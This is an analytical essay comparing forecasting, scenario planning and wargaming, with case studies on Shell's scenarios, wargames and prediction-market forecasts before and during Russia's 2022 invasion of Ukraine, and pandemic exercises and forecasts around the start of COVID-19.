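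The stock market crash of October 1987 illustrates the trouble with statistics. People commonly assume that price changes follow a normal distribution. Under that assumption, a fall that large was 20 standard deviations from the average and should not have happened in billions of lifetimes of the universe. The assumption worked well for ordinary days, which made up nearly all the data.

Experts have a similar problem. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, and their probability estimates are very good. Life insurance underwriters may wait 20 years to learn whether a customer was a bad risk, and in one experiment they judged risks little better than laypeople. Someone who estimates the chance of a nuclear accident may never learn whether the estimate was reasonable.

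Goodwin and Wright view Delphi more favourably. They note that in Rowe and Wright's review, Delphi panels also beat the average of separate individual answers in 12 studies, did worse in two and tied in two. This is stronger evidence that exchanging views can improve on simple averaging than Graefe and Armstrong's single experiment provides. In another experiment, panellists who received each other's reasons changed their forecasts less often than those who received only numbers, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. Neither result came from forecasting events as rare as an oil embargo.

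Scenario planning avoids one of these difficulties by not asking for probabilities, but this makes it harder for an organisation to decide how much to spend on each danger. In Goodwin and Wright's example, a reliable probability of an earthquake, even a tiny one, lets a government work out how much protection is worth buying. Some crisis managers recommend preparing for a wide range of disasters instead, but Goodwin and Wright complain that these managers do not say whether the benefits justify the expense or which disasters should come first.

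Scenario planning also depends on what its participants find plausible. Goodwin and Wright suggest that planners first imagine much better and much worse results than usual for an organisation's main objectives, and then ask what could cause them. At Shell in January 1973, planners would have asked how oil could reach $12 a barrel. They already had most of the answer, so the question might have led them to raise their highest price. But the method cannot help when no participant can think of the causes, because participants will dismiss an outcome they cannot explain.

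Because of this, Goodwin and Wright also advise organisations to protect themselves against surprises they have not imagined. They recommend checking whether a plan is flexible, whether it makes the organisation less dependent on one product or group of customers, and whether it can be insured. They also propose having some participants attack a plan, or having two groups argue for opposing plans. In an experiment they cite, participants thought both methods led to better recommendations than a discussion aimed at consensus, but nobody checked whether the participants had become better at anticipating events.

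In their case against forecasting, Goodwin and Wright argue persuasively that each method has limits. They do not compare the methods' performance on the same set of rare events, however, so their argument does not show that the methods are equally weak.

### Why scenarios often fail to reach decisions

Even a good scenario may not change what a company does. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe two recent American cases they know first-hand. At a large transport company, senior managers had lively discussions about the future of electric trucks but were reluctant to present their scenarios to the top executives. One engineer explained that his colleagues were trained to argue from evidence and data, and the scenarios might look like fiction. At a city water utility, planners gave their scenarios to operational managers, most of whom did not know what to do with them. When someone proposed another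 exercise ten years later, few wanted to take part.

The managers' reaction was partly reasonable. A manager with a budget needs to know which pipe to replace, and cannot learn that from four stories about the year 2050. Wack reports the same response to Shell's first scenarios in 1971, from executives who were used to risking millions of dollars on exploratory wells. Geological theories and earlier wells guided their drilling decisions, but they had no way of judging between the several uncertain futures in the scenarios.

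Schoemaker and Phadnis therefore recommend attaching scenarios to decisions. A company might build a factory in stages, for example, and choose in advance which signs would lead it to continue or stop. They also advise companies to watch for events that fit none of their scenarios, since these may show that the whole set needs replacing. The US Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, had 15 experts review about 20 such signals every quarter. This helped it notice that businesses were slower than expected to adopt radio tags for tracking goods, and it adjusted its plans.

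Their main success story is a chemical company they call Alchemy, which tested its Asian supply chain against four scenarios in about 2011. By mid-2014, projects that suited most of the scenarios were going smoothly, while the company was suspending those that suited only one. This shows that the scenarios stayed connected to decisions for three years, which did not happen at the water utility. It is weaker evidence that the decisions were good, because managers who have labelled a project as risky may be quicker to give up on it.

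Schoemaker founded a company specialising in scenario planning, and the article is sometimes more favourable to the method than the research behind it. He and Phadnis write that scenarios led senior transport experts away from immediate construction and towards flexible approaches. In the experiment they cite, however, half of the experts' choices after the workshop were still for the least flexible option.

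## Wargames and forecasts before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine

The record before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 is much better than the one for Shell, because nobody put the same dated questions to Shell's planners and to other oil forecasters. In the weeks before the invasion, a team at Marine Corps University in Virginia played it out as a wargame, while hundreds of people on forecasting websites gave public probabilities that it would happen. The wargamers came close on where Russian troops would go, and the forecasters gave rising probabilities of an invasion, but almost everyone overestimated the Russian army.

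### The game at Marine Corps University

The university ran its four-day game in the two weeks before the invasion. Lacey, Barrick and Barrick (2022), in *The Wargame Before the War*, say that one of them ran it and the other two played the Ukrainian and Russian forces. James Lacey is a professor of war studies, Tim Barrick directs the university's wargaming, and Nathan Barrick is a former army specialist on Russia. Each turn represented one day. The scenario began with the invasion, so the players never had to judge whether Russia would attack. Lacey and his co-authors do not explain how they decided the results of combat.

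The Russian side opened with missile and air strikes on Ukraine's air force and air defences. It used only a fraction of its firepower and spared four regional headquarters, so that Ukrainian commanders could pass on an order to surrender if the government fell. Its ground forces then advanced on Kyiv from the north, around Kharkiv in the east, and out of Donetsk and Crimea. The Ukrainian side pulled most of its 17 to 20 battalions in the Donbas back towards the Dnieper river, and the Russian side overran at least six of them on the way.

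After three days of simulated fighting, Russian troops were closing in on the eastern approaches to Kyiv, starting to encircle Kharkiv and fighting for Kherson in the south. The defences north of Kyiv had held. Lacey and colleagues write that this closely matched the real map on the fifth day of the war, with two major differences. The real Russian army pushed harder towards Kyiv down the west side of the Dnieper, and it paused at Kherson while part of the southern force turned towards Mariupol.

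A third difference mattered more than either of these. In the game, Russia had virtually wiped out the Ukrainian air force by day three, losing 30 to 40 aircraft. In the real war, Ukraine's air defences were still working on day five, and its pilots were reportedly flying more than 30 sorties a day. The Russian advances looked similar on the map, but the simulated invasion was going much better than the real one.

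Some of the resemblance was easy to achieve. Russia had been massing troops openly for months, and few routes lead from the border to Kyiv or Kharkiv. An analyst with a good map might have quickly marked the same routes, but no one has published such a map to compare with the game. The game's time limit also made it look more accurate. The Russian players wanted a longer bombardment before their ground attack, but attacked early because they were running out of time to play. The real army attacked on the ground immediately, so a longer game would have looked less accurate. Rubel calls a distortion caused by the way a game is run a "game artifact".

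The account also came out on 2 March, a week into the war. It reports that the players had discussed both major deviations, and that nearly everything in the war up to then had either happened in the game or come up in conversation. Without a list written beforehand, we can't tell how much credit the players deserve for these conversations.

The Russian side's restraint in the wargame is more impressive. Many Western observers expected Russia to begin with an overwhelming bombardment, and were surprised when it tried to rush to Kyiv and topple the government instead. The player commanding the Russians had chosen the same approach, hoping for a quick surrender, although nothing on the map required it. We would expect this sort of result if playing a role helps people predict decisions, as it did in Green's experiments.

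### What RAND had assumed about the Russian army

RAND ran a series of wargames in 2014 and 2015 to examine how a Russian invasion of the Baltic states would go, and described the findings as "unambiguous". Shlapak and Johnson (2016) report that Russian forces could reach the capitals of Estonia and Latvia in less than 60 hours.

The analyst Michael Kofman criticised this work, and Mueller, Shlapak and colleagues replied in *In Defense of a Wargame* (2016). The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming the Defense of the Baltics* (2016) quotes them as saying that the whole point was to "explore, develop, test, and refine concepts", based on their best understanding of Russian and NATO capabilities. That is a reasonable defence of using a game to think through a problem, but the 60-hour figure is still unreliable if they misunderstood those capabilities.

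In mid-2022, RAND researchers who had helped design and run such games met to discuss why the Russian army was doing so much worse than it had in the simulations. *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) summarises their conclusions. Russia had expected Ukrainian resistance to collapse and had not prepared for a serious fight, whereas the game designers had assumed that it would prepare properly for a war against NATO. Russian troops also had supply problems almost from the start. They were less well equipped and trained than the researchers had expected, and they could not repeat on a large scale what they had done in small operations in Syria and the Donbas.

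Russia's bad planning in Ukraine is weak evidence of how it would plan another war, and Gentile and colleagues warn against assuming that it would repeat the mistake. Poor supply and training cast more doubt on the Baltic results, because they would also slow an advance on Riga. Still, Ukraine is far larger than the Baltic states and had far more troops, so Russia's failure to take Kyiv does not show that it would have failed to take Tallinn.

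Playing the Baltic games more often would not have exposed these errors. An opponent can surprise a player with an unexpected move, but a shortage of working trucks could not come up in play because the designers had left it out.

### Would Russia invade?

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast and the organisers publish a combined probability. Its *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) lists the community's forecasts of whether Russia would invade in 2022. The last column gives the Brier score each forecast would have earned on its own.

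| Date | Probability of invasion | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December | 35% | 0.845 |
| 18 January | 52% | 0.461 |
| 12 February | 65% | 0.245 |
| 19 February | 75% | 0.125 |
| 22 February | 89% | 0.024 |

Anyone who followed the Metaculus forecast had five weeks' notice that an invasion was more likely than not, which is a good record. Metaculus describes the rise as steady, but it chose dates that leave out a dip. *Ukraine Warcasting*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the forecast as 44% on 31 January and 49% on 2 February.

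Giving more weight to forecasters with better records did not help in this case. According to *900 Forecasters on Whether Russia Will Invade Ukraine*, Metaculus's weighted forecast stood at 65% when the plain median of its community was 79%. A single question is not enough evidence to conclude that weighting is a bad idea.

Other sites were slower to expect an invasion or are harder to judge. Manifold, where people bet play money, was at 36% on 14 February and barely reached 50% before the invasion. The 377 forecasters on Good Judgment Open's *Between 30 December 2021 and 31 May 2022, will NATO and/or a* (2021) ended with 100% on the right answer, an invasion reaching beyond the Donetsk and Luhansk regions, but they could revise their forecasts until the invasion was under way. The 174 forecasters on RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) gave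 a final probability of 89% that at least 50,000 Russian troops would enter. The organisers did not settle that question until 28 February, so the figure may include forecasts made after the troops had crossed the border.

Experts answering without any structured method also did reasonably well. For *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report*, Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues (2022) asked American scholars of international relations between 16 December and 31 January whether Russia would use new military force against Ukraine in the next year. Of 378 respondents, 56% said yes, 20% said no and 24% did not know. Metaculus forecasts were mostly between 35% and 52% over the same weeks. The two can't be compared directly, because a smaller attack would have counted as a yes in the poll and the share of people saying yes is not a probability. But the poll makes it hard to claim that experts in general dismissed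 the danger.

Many who dismissed the prospect of an invasion thought that invading would be a mistake. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, a survey of what experts wrote at the time, found that they mostly argued from the enormous harm to Russia. They gave too little weight to the regime's growing appetite for risk and its poor information about Ukraine and the West. Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster whom 80,000 Hours (2022) interviewed in April, had made the same error in January, when he thought an invasion made no sense and so would probably not happen. He calls this "mirror imaging", the assumption that other people see a situation as you do.

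Clay Graubard, who appeared in the same interview, did much better. He put the chance of invasion at 62% around 1 January, 88% at the start of February and at least 99% by 20 or 21 February. Towards the end he was spending eight or nine hours a day on this question. His success suggests that a well-informed individual can sometimes beat the crowd, but 80,000 Hours invited him after he had been right, and at least one forecaster was likely to be right anyway.

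Commentators often predicted either the invasion or the strong Ukrainian resistance correctly, but not both. *Ukraine Warcasting* gives several examples. The strategist Edward Luttwak argued that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine, and concluded that Putin would not try. The writer Richard Hanania gave a 65% chance of invasion on 2 February, well above Metaculus, but expected Ukrainian resistance to collapse as the Afghan government's had in Kabul. Both assumed that Putin understood how hard the war would be. He misjudged it and invaded, and Ukraine resisted strongly. The players at Marine Corps University avoided this error because their game started with the invasion, so they could not conclude that Putin would be deterred by the difficulty of the war.

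### Would Kyiv fall?

Forecasters paid much less attention to what would happen after an invasion. The Metaculus question *Will Russian troops enter Kyiv, Ukraine before December 31, 2022?* eventually drew 760 forecasters. On 11 February, the community forecast was reportedly only 8%. With a 65% chance of invasion, that implies about a one-in-eight chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv if Russia invaded (0.08 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.12). The Russian player in the wargame made Kyiv an early target.

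This is some evidence that the game drew attention to a development the crowd underrated. The evidence would be stronger if Metaculus had not resolved the question as ambiguous. Russian troops fought on the edge of the city but never took it.

Once the war began, forecasters erred in the opposite direction, overestimating Russia's chance of capturing Kyiv. On the first day, Metaculus put the chance that Kyiv would fall by 1 April as high as 90%, which would give a Brier score of 1.62, where 2 is the worst possible. The Metaculus forecast was still 69% on 28 February, when a similar question on Manifold stood at 54%. *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022) reports that the Metaculus forecast had fallen to 14% by 14 March, and *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) reports that it was 2% a week later.

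The forecasters had started with the same mistaken view of the Russian army as RAND. De Neufville says he mostly accepted the experts' consensus because he knew too little to question it. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* says the experts' judgements of the two armies were "wildly at variance with reality" and that their certainty was just as remarkable. Pooling forecasts could not correct an error the forecasters shared, but the crowd changed its mind in under three weeks as evidence arrived.

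### A second game, played forward

The Marine Corps team resumed its game in the war's second month, and the Modern War Institute (2022) published the results. This was a better test than the first game because the players committed to their moves before the events happened. Each turn now covered three months, and the team's advisers included two experts on Russian decision-making and a retired Ukrainian colonel.

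The team first assumed that Russia would wear down Ukraine's army over four months and occupy the whole country. Counting up losses and playing out the summer led them to predict a twelve-month stalemate instead, in which Russia could not take Kyiv or Odesa and Ukraine could not drive the Russians out of the land they held.

They were right about Kyiv and Odesa. But Ukraine recaptured most of the occupied part of the Kharkiv region in September and the city of Kherson in November. In the game, Ukraine had withdrawn much of its army from the Donbas, which it did not do in the war. The real Putin concentrated on the east, but the player acting as Putin overruled generals who wanted to do that and attacked towards Odesa.

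The game's result was more accurate than the players' first assumption, but how much of the improvement came from playing is unclear. The players had also carefully reviewed public evidence about Russian losses, and the Metaculus crowd had become much more hopeful about Ukraine by late March without playing a game.

The second article also undermines a claim in the first. On 2 March, Lacey and his co-authors wrote that the war so far had not much surprised anyone involved. A few weeks later they wrote that the idea of Ukraine holding its own a year on had "seemed absurd in late February", so the first game had not prepared them for Russia's failure, even though it had prepared them for Russia's moves.

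| Method | Question it addressed | What it got right | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Marine Corps game | If Russia invades, how will the first days go? | Main lines of attack; early move on Kyiv; limited bombardment | Survival of Ukraine's air force and air defences |
| RAND's Baltic games | How quickly could Russia reach the Baltic capitals? | Untested | Weak supply and training, judging by Ukraine |
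| Metaculus, before the war | Will Russia invade in 2022? | More likely than not by mid-January; 89% two days before | Only 35% in December |
| Metaculus, during the war | Will Kyiv fall by 1 April? | Down to 14% by 14 March | As high as 90% on the first day |
| Scholars polled by Hendrix and colleagues | Will Russia use new force within a year? | 56% said yes | 44% said no or did not know |
| Second Marine Corps game | How will the next year go? | Russia would not take Kyiv or Odesa | Ukraine's successful counter-offensives |

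### Errors in earlier professional games

Two games about one war are a small sample. *Professional Wargaming* (Curry, 2020) compares the rules of declassified games from 1896 onwards with later events and with each other. John Curry, who republishes old military games through his History of Wargaming Project, concludes that professional games have more often than not been flawed guides to future conflict.

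Curry's clearest evidence comes from Cold War tank combat. Several armies' wargame rule books give the chance that a Soviet T-62 would hit and destroy a stationary British Chieftain tank at 750 metres. The figures are 6%, 50%, 69% and 96%. The 6% is for a 30-second turn and the 96% is for a single shot, which makes the gap even harder to explain. Whatever the true figure, most of these rules were badly wrong. Officers who trained with the 6% rules would have learned very different lessons about meeting a T-62 from those who trained with the 96% rules, though Curry did not study how far such errors affected what players learned.

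Designers also left out supply trucks. A Soviet tank division had only 250 supply vehicles before the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, compared with 1,500 in 1980. Curry calculates that until the mid-1970s a Soviet invasion of Western Europe would have run out of supplies in about three days if NATO had fought back. He noticed the problem while playing a hobby game in which units could not move without supplies, and he found no sign of it in the professional games whose records he could check. Many records of professional games are lost or still classified, so he may have missed a game that included it. Supply was also among the things that RAND's researchers thought had gone wrong for Russia in 2022.

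Some of Curry's verdicts now look premature. He criticised *Millennium Wars: Ukraine*, a 2003 board game whose designer imagined Russia sending about 150,000 troops into Ukraine and NATO sending as many to stop them. This seemed completely wrong when compared with the small war that began in the Donbas in 2014. Two years after Curry's article, Russia invaded with roughly 150,000 troops, though the designer was still wrong about NATO. A game that sets no date for its scenario can seem wrong or right depending on when someone checks it. Questions in forecasting tournaments avoid this problem because they have deadlines.

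Curry chose his examples to show that errors occur, so we can't infer from them how common errors are. He calls for studies of large samples of old games, which would be wargaming's closest equivalent to the average score in a forecasting tournament.

### Nimitz and the Naval War College

Supporters of wargaming often quote Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War. In 1950 he told the Naval War College that its students had played out the war with Japan so often and in so many ways that nothing in it was a surprise "except the Kamikaze tactics towards the end of the war".

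The surviving rules do not support such a strong claim. Curry compared the college's 1936 rules and scenarios with what happened in the war. The designers expected a decisive battle between big-gun ships, fought mostly by day under central command. They gave aircraft a minor role and left out convoys. In fact, air power dominated, there were many smaller battles, and most gunnery actions took place at night, when the Japanese fought particularly well.

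Japan also had the Long Lance, a torpedo with a range of about 20,000 metres. The Americans did not realise this until 1943, and until then they blamed its hits on submarines. Curry reasonably says the game designers were not at fault, because they could not include a weapon that American intelligence knew nothing about. But the case limits Schelling's argument that an opponent will think of moves you have not, because the "Japanese" players at the college were American officers, who could invent new tactics but could not reveal a torpedo they did not know about.

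Nimitz can be partly defended. The 1936 rules come from one year in two decades of games, and Curry himself warns against judging the games by their rules alone. The historian John Lillard studied records of the games themselves and found that many scenarios differed from the later war, some of them deliberately, because instructors wanted officers to practise coping with the unexpected. Another historian, Norman Friedman, thought the games had probably made a vital difference to the navy's tactics and strategy.

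But playing the war "in so many different ways" has the same drawback as writing a very long list of possibilities, because either will include most later developments somewhere. The games could help an officer recognise a development when it came without having led him to expect it. Nimitz was also speaking five years after the war, to the college that had run the games.

### Whether wargames can predict

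Most professional wargamers say that they are not trying to predict, but they are less consistent about this when a game turns out well. Lacey and his co-authors urged great caution about using wargames for prediction, then wrote that no strategist would have been shocked by the war if the White House had played their game. In their second article, they wrote that the first game had predicted almost all of Russia's major movements.

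Rubel holds that a game can never be truly predictive, but he still thinks its lessons have to be accurate. If players learn that one action tends to lead to another, the lesson is useful only if the same is true in a real war. On this view, wargamers have to care about accuracy even if they don't claim to predict anything, because playing a game that teaches false causes is worse than not playing one.

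Wargamers have been slow to check their games against later events. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) reports the work of a group of experienced wargamers who met to define a valid game. Their working definition requires suitable objectives, play that follows the design, honest reporting and acceptance by the sponsor. It does not require agreement with later events, though the group called the definition insufficient. The group also noted that wargaming has the usual conditions for scientific fraud: people under career pressure who think they already know the answer, in a field where no one expects to reproduce a result. It recommended using independent reviewers, making sure the sponsor's side can lose, and keeping the sponsor from playing that side or judging the results.

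One of Curry's success stories involved much more checking than this. Between 1942 and 1945, a Royal Navy captain and his staff re-enacted recent German submarine attacks on Atlantic convoys, using reports from the escort ships. They worked out where the submarines must have been, devised tactics to catch them, and taught those tactics to escort commanders. The commanders used the tactics at sea and reported what happened, and the staff adjusted the next games. The staff could correct their mistakes because the same kind of battle kept recurring. Designers preparing for a war that has not started, as RAND's were in the Baltic games, have no such reports.

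## Pandemic exercises and forecasts around the start of COVID-19

Between 2016 and 2019, British and American organisers ran at least four pandemic exercises. Participants described many of the problems of 2020, but governments had dealt with few of them by the time the virus arrived. Forecasters began making predictions only after the outbreak in Wuhan was in the news. They gave dates and numbers, but many of their numbers were far too low in the weeks when a warning would have been most useful.

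### A danger already on every list

A pandemic was a recognized risk before COVID-19. Influenza pandemics had begun in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, about one every 25 years, which implies a roughly one in three chance of a pandemic starting in any decade (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34). Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK's official Covid-19 Inquiry, notes in *Module 1 report* (2024) that the World Health Organization (WHO) included SARS and MERS, two deadly coronaviruses, among its research priorities in 2017. A year later it added "Disease X", a placeholder for a disease caused by an unknown germ.

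In 2008, the US National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range assessments for policymakers, also warned that a "novel, highly transmissible, and virulent human respiratory illness" could start a pandemic. Its report, Global Trends 2025, named bird flu as a likely cause and the SARS coronavirus as another possibility, and said the disease would probably emerge somewhere like China or Southeast Asia. The 2017 edition included an imagined history in which a pandemic in 2023 cut international travel and slowed trade.

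These passages seem prescient today, but they gave no probabilities. Tetlock and other supporters of scored forecasts object to words like "could" because such words fit almost any probability. Swine flu became a pandemic within a year of the 2008 report but was mild, and it is unclear from the wording whether the report correctly forecast this. A finance ministry deciding how many masks to store would have learned more from the one-in-three base rate and an estimate of how often pandemics are severe.

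### What the exercises rehearsed

Exercise Cygnus took place in Britain from 18 to 20 October 2016. More than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local emergency planning groups and six prisons responded to "swan flu", an imaginary influenza that could infect half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the official account of the exercise, concludes that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. Local planners doubted that care homes could take all the patients hospitals wanted to discharge. Officials had made decisions about mass burials and rationing treatment without evidence of how the public would react. Reports from the eight local groups ranged from "under control" to "near catastrophic", and the department collating them struggled to form a coherent picture.

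Exercise Alice, a smaller British exercise eight months earlier, simulated a disease closer to COVID-19. In its scenario, a MERS outbreak grew from three hospital patients to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak in 2015, when it quarantined about 17,000 people, and discussed using hotels for isolation. According to Hallett, they agreed on 12 actions, including a plan for expanding testing and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation.

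In the American exercise Crimson Contagion, tourists catch a new influenza in China and carry it home by air. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran the main event from 13 to 16 August 2019 with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals, according to its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020). The scenario projected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States. HHS was responsible for leading the response but could not assign tasks to other departments or pay them for their help. It would have needed more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and supplies, and the country could not make enough masks, syringes or vaccines for itself.

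Event 201 is the best known of the four because its fictional disease was a new coronavirus. Gizmodo's *We're Not Ready for the Next Pandemic* reported that 15 experts and leaders from government and industry met at a New York hotel in October 2019 and watched bulletins from an invented news channel. According to Nautilus' *The Good and Bad News of a Coronavirus Pandemic Model*, the virus in the scenario passes from bats to pigs to people and kills 65 million within 18 months, with no chance of a vaccine in the first year. RallyPoint's *The Event 201 scenario*, a copy of the organisers' text, adds that the pandemic would continue until there was a vaccine or 80% to 90% of the world's population had been exposed.

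When the real outbreak began, people asked the organisers whether they had predicted it. They replied in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) that they had made no prediction. That was fair, since they had modelled the virus on earlier close calls and their numbers were far from what happened. Countries had reported just over 7 million deaths by March 2024, although the true toll is probably far higher, and Britain began vaccinating people in December 2020.

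The next table compares some of the problems from the exercises with what happened in 2020.

| Problem | Exercise | Did it occur in 2020? |
|---|---|---|
| Shortages of protective equipment | Crimson Contagion | Yes, in both countries |
| No way to expand testing quickly | Alice | Yes |
| Care homes under pressure from hospital discharges | Cygnus | Yes |
| Confusion over which federal agency did what | Crimson Contagion | Yes |
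| School closures disrupting work and family life | Cygnus, Crimson Contagion | Yes |
| No access to the federal disaster fund | Crimson Contagion | No; the president's emergency declaration of 13 March opened it |
| Disorder at pharmacies over scarce antiviral drugs | Cygnus | No; the stockpiled drugs were for influenza |

This is a good record, though many of the entries were already known. In June 2003, just after SARS reached Britain, health officials ran an exercise called Shipshape and produced a list that included contact tracing, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and a strategy for care homes.

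Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at Britain's public health laboratories, did about as well writing alone in 2003. He advised that the country needed more local laboratory capacity, contact tracers and isolation beds, and warned against repairing weaknesses with "quick fixes" whenever a threat appeared. His list matches what Britain lacked in early 2020 more closely than the lessons of Cygnus do. But Hallett had reason to quote an expert who turned out to be right, and others may have given worse advice that year. Mortimer and the Shipshape participants had also just watched SARS spread, which may explain their conclusions better than whether they worked alone or together.

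### What the players never had to face

Cygnus began in the seventh week of the British response, and Crimson Contagion began 47 days after the first American case. Both exercises therefore skipped the weeks when a government has to decide whether a small foreign outbreak justifies expensive action. In the real pandemic, day 47 fell in early March 2020, when the United States had confirmed only a few hundred cases. The Marine Corps wargame left a similar gap by starting with the invasion.

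Every list included a pandemic, but no British exercise rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or a lockdown. Hallett calls the stay-at-home order of 23 March 2020 "hitherto unimaginable". Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020) records a ministerial statement that Cygnus was not designed to identify ways of preventing widespread transmission. Its players practised coping with an influenza that would spread anyway, whereas South Korea and Taiwan had planned assuming they could stop an outbreak.

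The American exercise also missed a failure that delayed the early response. HHS's summary of the findings lists diagnostic tests among the supplies that might run short, but it doesn't mention that the first government test kits might be faulty, as many were in February 2020.

### What forecasters said from January to March 2020

Forecasting sites reacted quickly. The Metaculus question *How many human infections of the 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will be* (2020) opened on 19 January and asked for the number of infections before 2021. In *Prediction Tools Can Save Lives in the COVID-19 Crisis*, Aguirre, Laughlin and Dempsey count more than 18,000 Metaculus predictions about the disease from late January until they wrote the article.

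But the people writing the questions also underestimated the outbreak, and forecasters who expected a catastrophe had no way to say how large it would be. That first question's scale stopped at 100,000 infections. When it closed on 10 February, forecasters gave a 79% chance that the answer was above that. Good Judgment Open's *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19) will the World* (2020) opened on 21 February and asked how many deaths the WHO would report by 1 June. The highest available answer was "More than 5,500", and the count had passed 5,500 by 15 March, eleven weeks before the deadline.

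The table lists forecasts that have a known date.

| Date in 2020 | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | Metaculus | Median of about 3,500 deaths before 2021 | About 5.1 million |
| Early February | Metaculus | Median of just over 10,000 deaths before 2021 | About 5.1 million |
| 20 February | Superforecasters | 3% chance of more than 200,000 cases reported to the WHO by 20 March | Passed 200,000 by 19 March |
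| 6 March | Superforecasters | 51% chance of no quarter of shrinking GDP in the euro area from July 2019 to the end of 2020 | GDP shrank in both of the first two quarters of 2020 |
| 13 March | Superforecasters | 13% chance of more than 200,000 cases by 20 March | Passed 200,000 by 19 March |
| 16–17 March | Surveyed experts | US cases on 29 March about six times too low | About 139,000 |
| 28 March | Metaculus | Median of 331 million infections before 2021; 29% chance of more than 1 billion | More than 1 billion |

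The superforecasters' 3% is the most striking entry. The Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication's *New blog* reports that they saw no reason to change it two weeks later. Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020), a public version of the question, confirms the outcome. The 3% has a Brier score of 1.88 when treated as a yes-or-no forecast, close to the worst possible. In the superforecasters' defence, nearly all the known cases on 20 February were in China, where growth was slowing sharply. Extending China's January growth rate into March would have produced a large overestimate.

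The forecast of 13 March is harder to defend. The superforecasters gave an 86% chance that the worldwide total on 20 March would be between 100,000 and 200,000 cases, and the WHO reported about 234,000. Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), which published the forecast, noted that the total had risen by about 7,000 in a day to 125,288, and would reach around 190,000 by 20 March at that rate. But roughly 81,000 of the 125,288 cases were in China, where the count had almost stopped rising. Cases elsewhere had grown by nearly a fifth in one day, from about 37,000 to 44,000. Eight more days of such growth would have brought the worldwide total to around 250,000, and even the slower growth of the day before would have brought it to about 220,000.

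The forecasters also adjusted too slowly on the economy. In early February they gave the euro area a 78% chance of avoiding even one bad quarter, and in the figures Eurasia Group published on 6 March they still gave it 51%. Good Judgment's *Will Coronavirus Cause a US Recession in 2020* reports that they doubled the probability of an American recession from 18% in January to 36% in March. Economists later dated the start of that recession to February.

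Subject experts also struggled. By 17 February, the researcher McAndrew was surveying experts about American case counts. Hot Air's *Experts polled two weeks ago badly underestimated* (2020) describes a mid-March survey in which the experts' forecast for 29 March was about a sixth of the actual count. A week later their consensus was 117,000, much closer to the actual 139,000. The first forecast was too low partly because American laboratories went from at most 15,000 tests a day to 100,000 in under two weeks, and so found far more of the infections. We can't say whether experts or superforecasters did better, because they answered different questions on different days.

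Jgalt (2020) posed the Metaculus question *How many people will die as a result of the 2019 novel* on 27 January, four days after China closed off Wuhan. The median forecasts for deaths look absurd now, but the crowd also gave a 2% to 3% chance of more than 100 million deaths, according to comments under *Concerning the recent Wuhan coronavirus outbreak*, a late-January post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Forecasters were very unsure, and a government that looked at the whole range instead of only the median would have seen a reason to prepare.

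The post itself was one of the clearest early warnings. Its author estimated a more than 2% chance that the virus would kill over 50 million people within a year, and urged readers to prepare. A commenter offered an even bet that confirmed deaths in 2020 would not pass 10,000. The author later recalled staying silent for a while for fear of being alarmist, until two friends argued that other people were quiet because they had no model of the outbreak. The conversation helped someone take an unlikely danger seriously, as supporters of group exercises hope those exercises will. But the author admits that many doomsayers are always wrong.

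Some forecasts that look excellent were made too late to be useful. The Good Judgment Open crowd ended up assigning 100% to the correct range of cases, but it could revise its forecast until the count was almost known. Metaculus' *How many total confirmed cases of novel coronavirus will be reported in* (2020) had a final median of 302,000 for Europe on 27 March, close to the actual 287,000, but the question stayed open until the following day. Metaculus' *How many total confirmed cases of coronavirus outside of China will be* (2020) closed one day before the date being forecast, and its median of 7,850 was still below the actual 9,170. By contrast, Metaculus' *How many infections of COVID-19 will be estimated to have occurred before* (2020) closed nine months before the end of the period, so its median of 331 million, though also too low, is a real forecast.

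The exercises and the forecasts mostly answered different questions. On 20 February, a hospital manager needed to know that masks would run short and that this might happen within a month. Crimson Contagion had shown the shortage, but forecasters thought it very unlikely to happen that soon. Neither group could have supplied the other's answer, because the exercise designers had assumed a pandemic and the forecasting questions listed here were about cases, deaths and economic growth rather than masks or care homes.

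### What governments did with the findings

The UK government's *Annex A*, published with the Cygnus report in 2020, says that actions on all 22 recommendations "have been taken forward". Hallett found an official progress table from June 2020 that listed 14 of the 22 as incomplete. Both can be true, because an action can be taken forward without being finished. Officials had completed some of the planning for excess deaths and a draft pandemic bill, which ministers could adapt quickly in 2020. They had not finished planning for extra capacity in hospitals and social care.

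Her report also says that a subcommittee of the National Security Council discussed Cygnus in February 2017 and agreed that officials should consider more radical ways to slow transmission, and whether people in non-essential jobs should stay at home. The work plan that officials wrote two months later included neither. The subcommittee never met again, and the board responsible for the work held no meetings between November 2018 and November 2019, while the government moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. The 12 actions from Exercise Alice were never assigned to anyone, and the briefing on South Korea was never completed.

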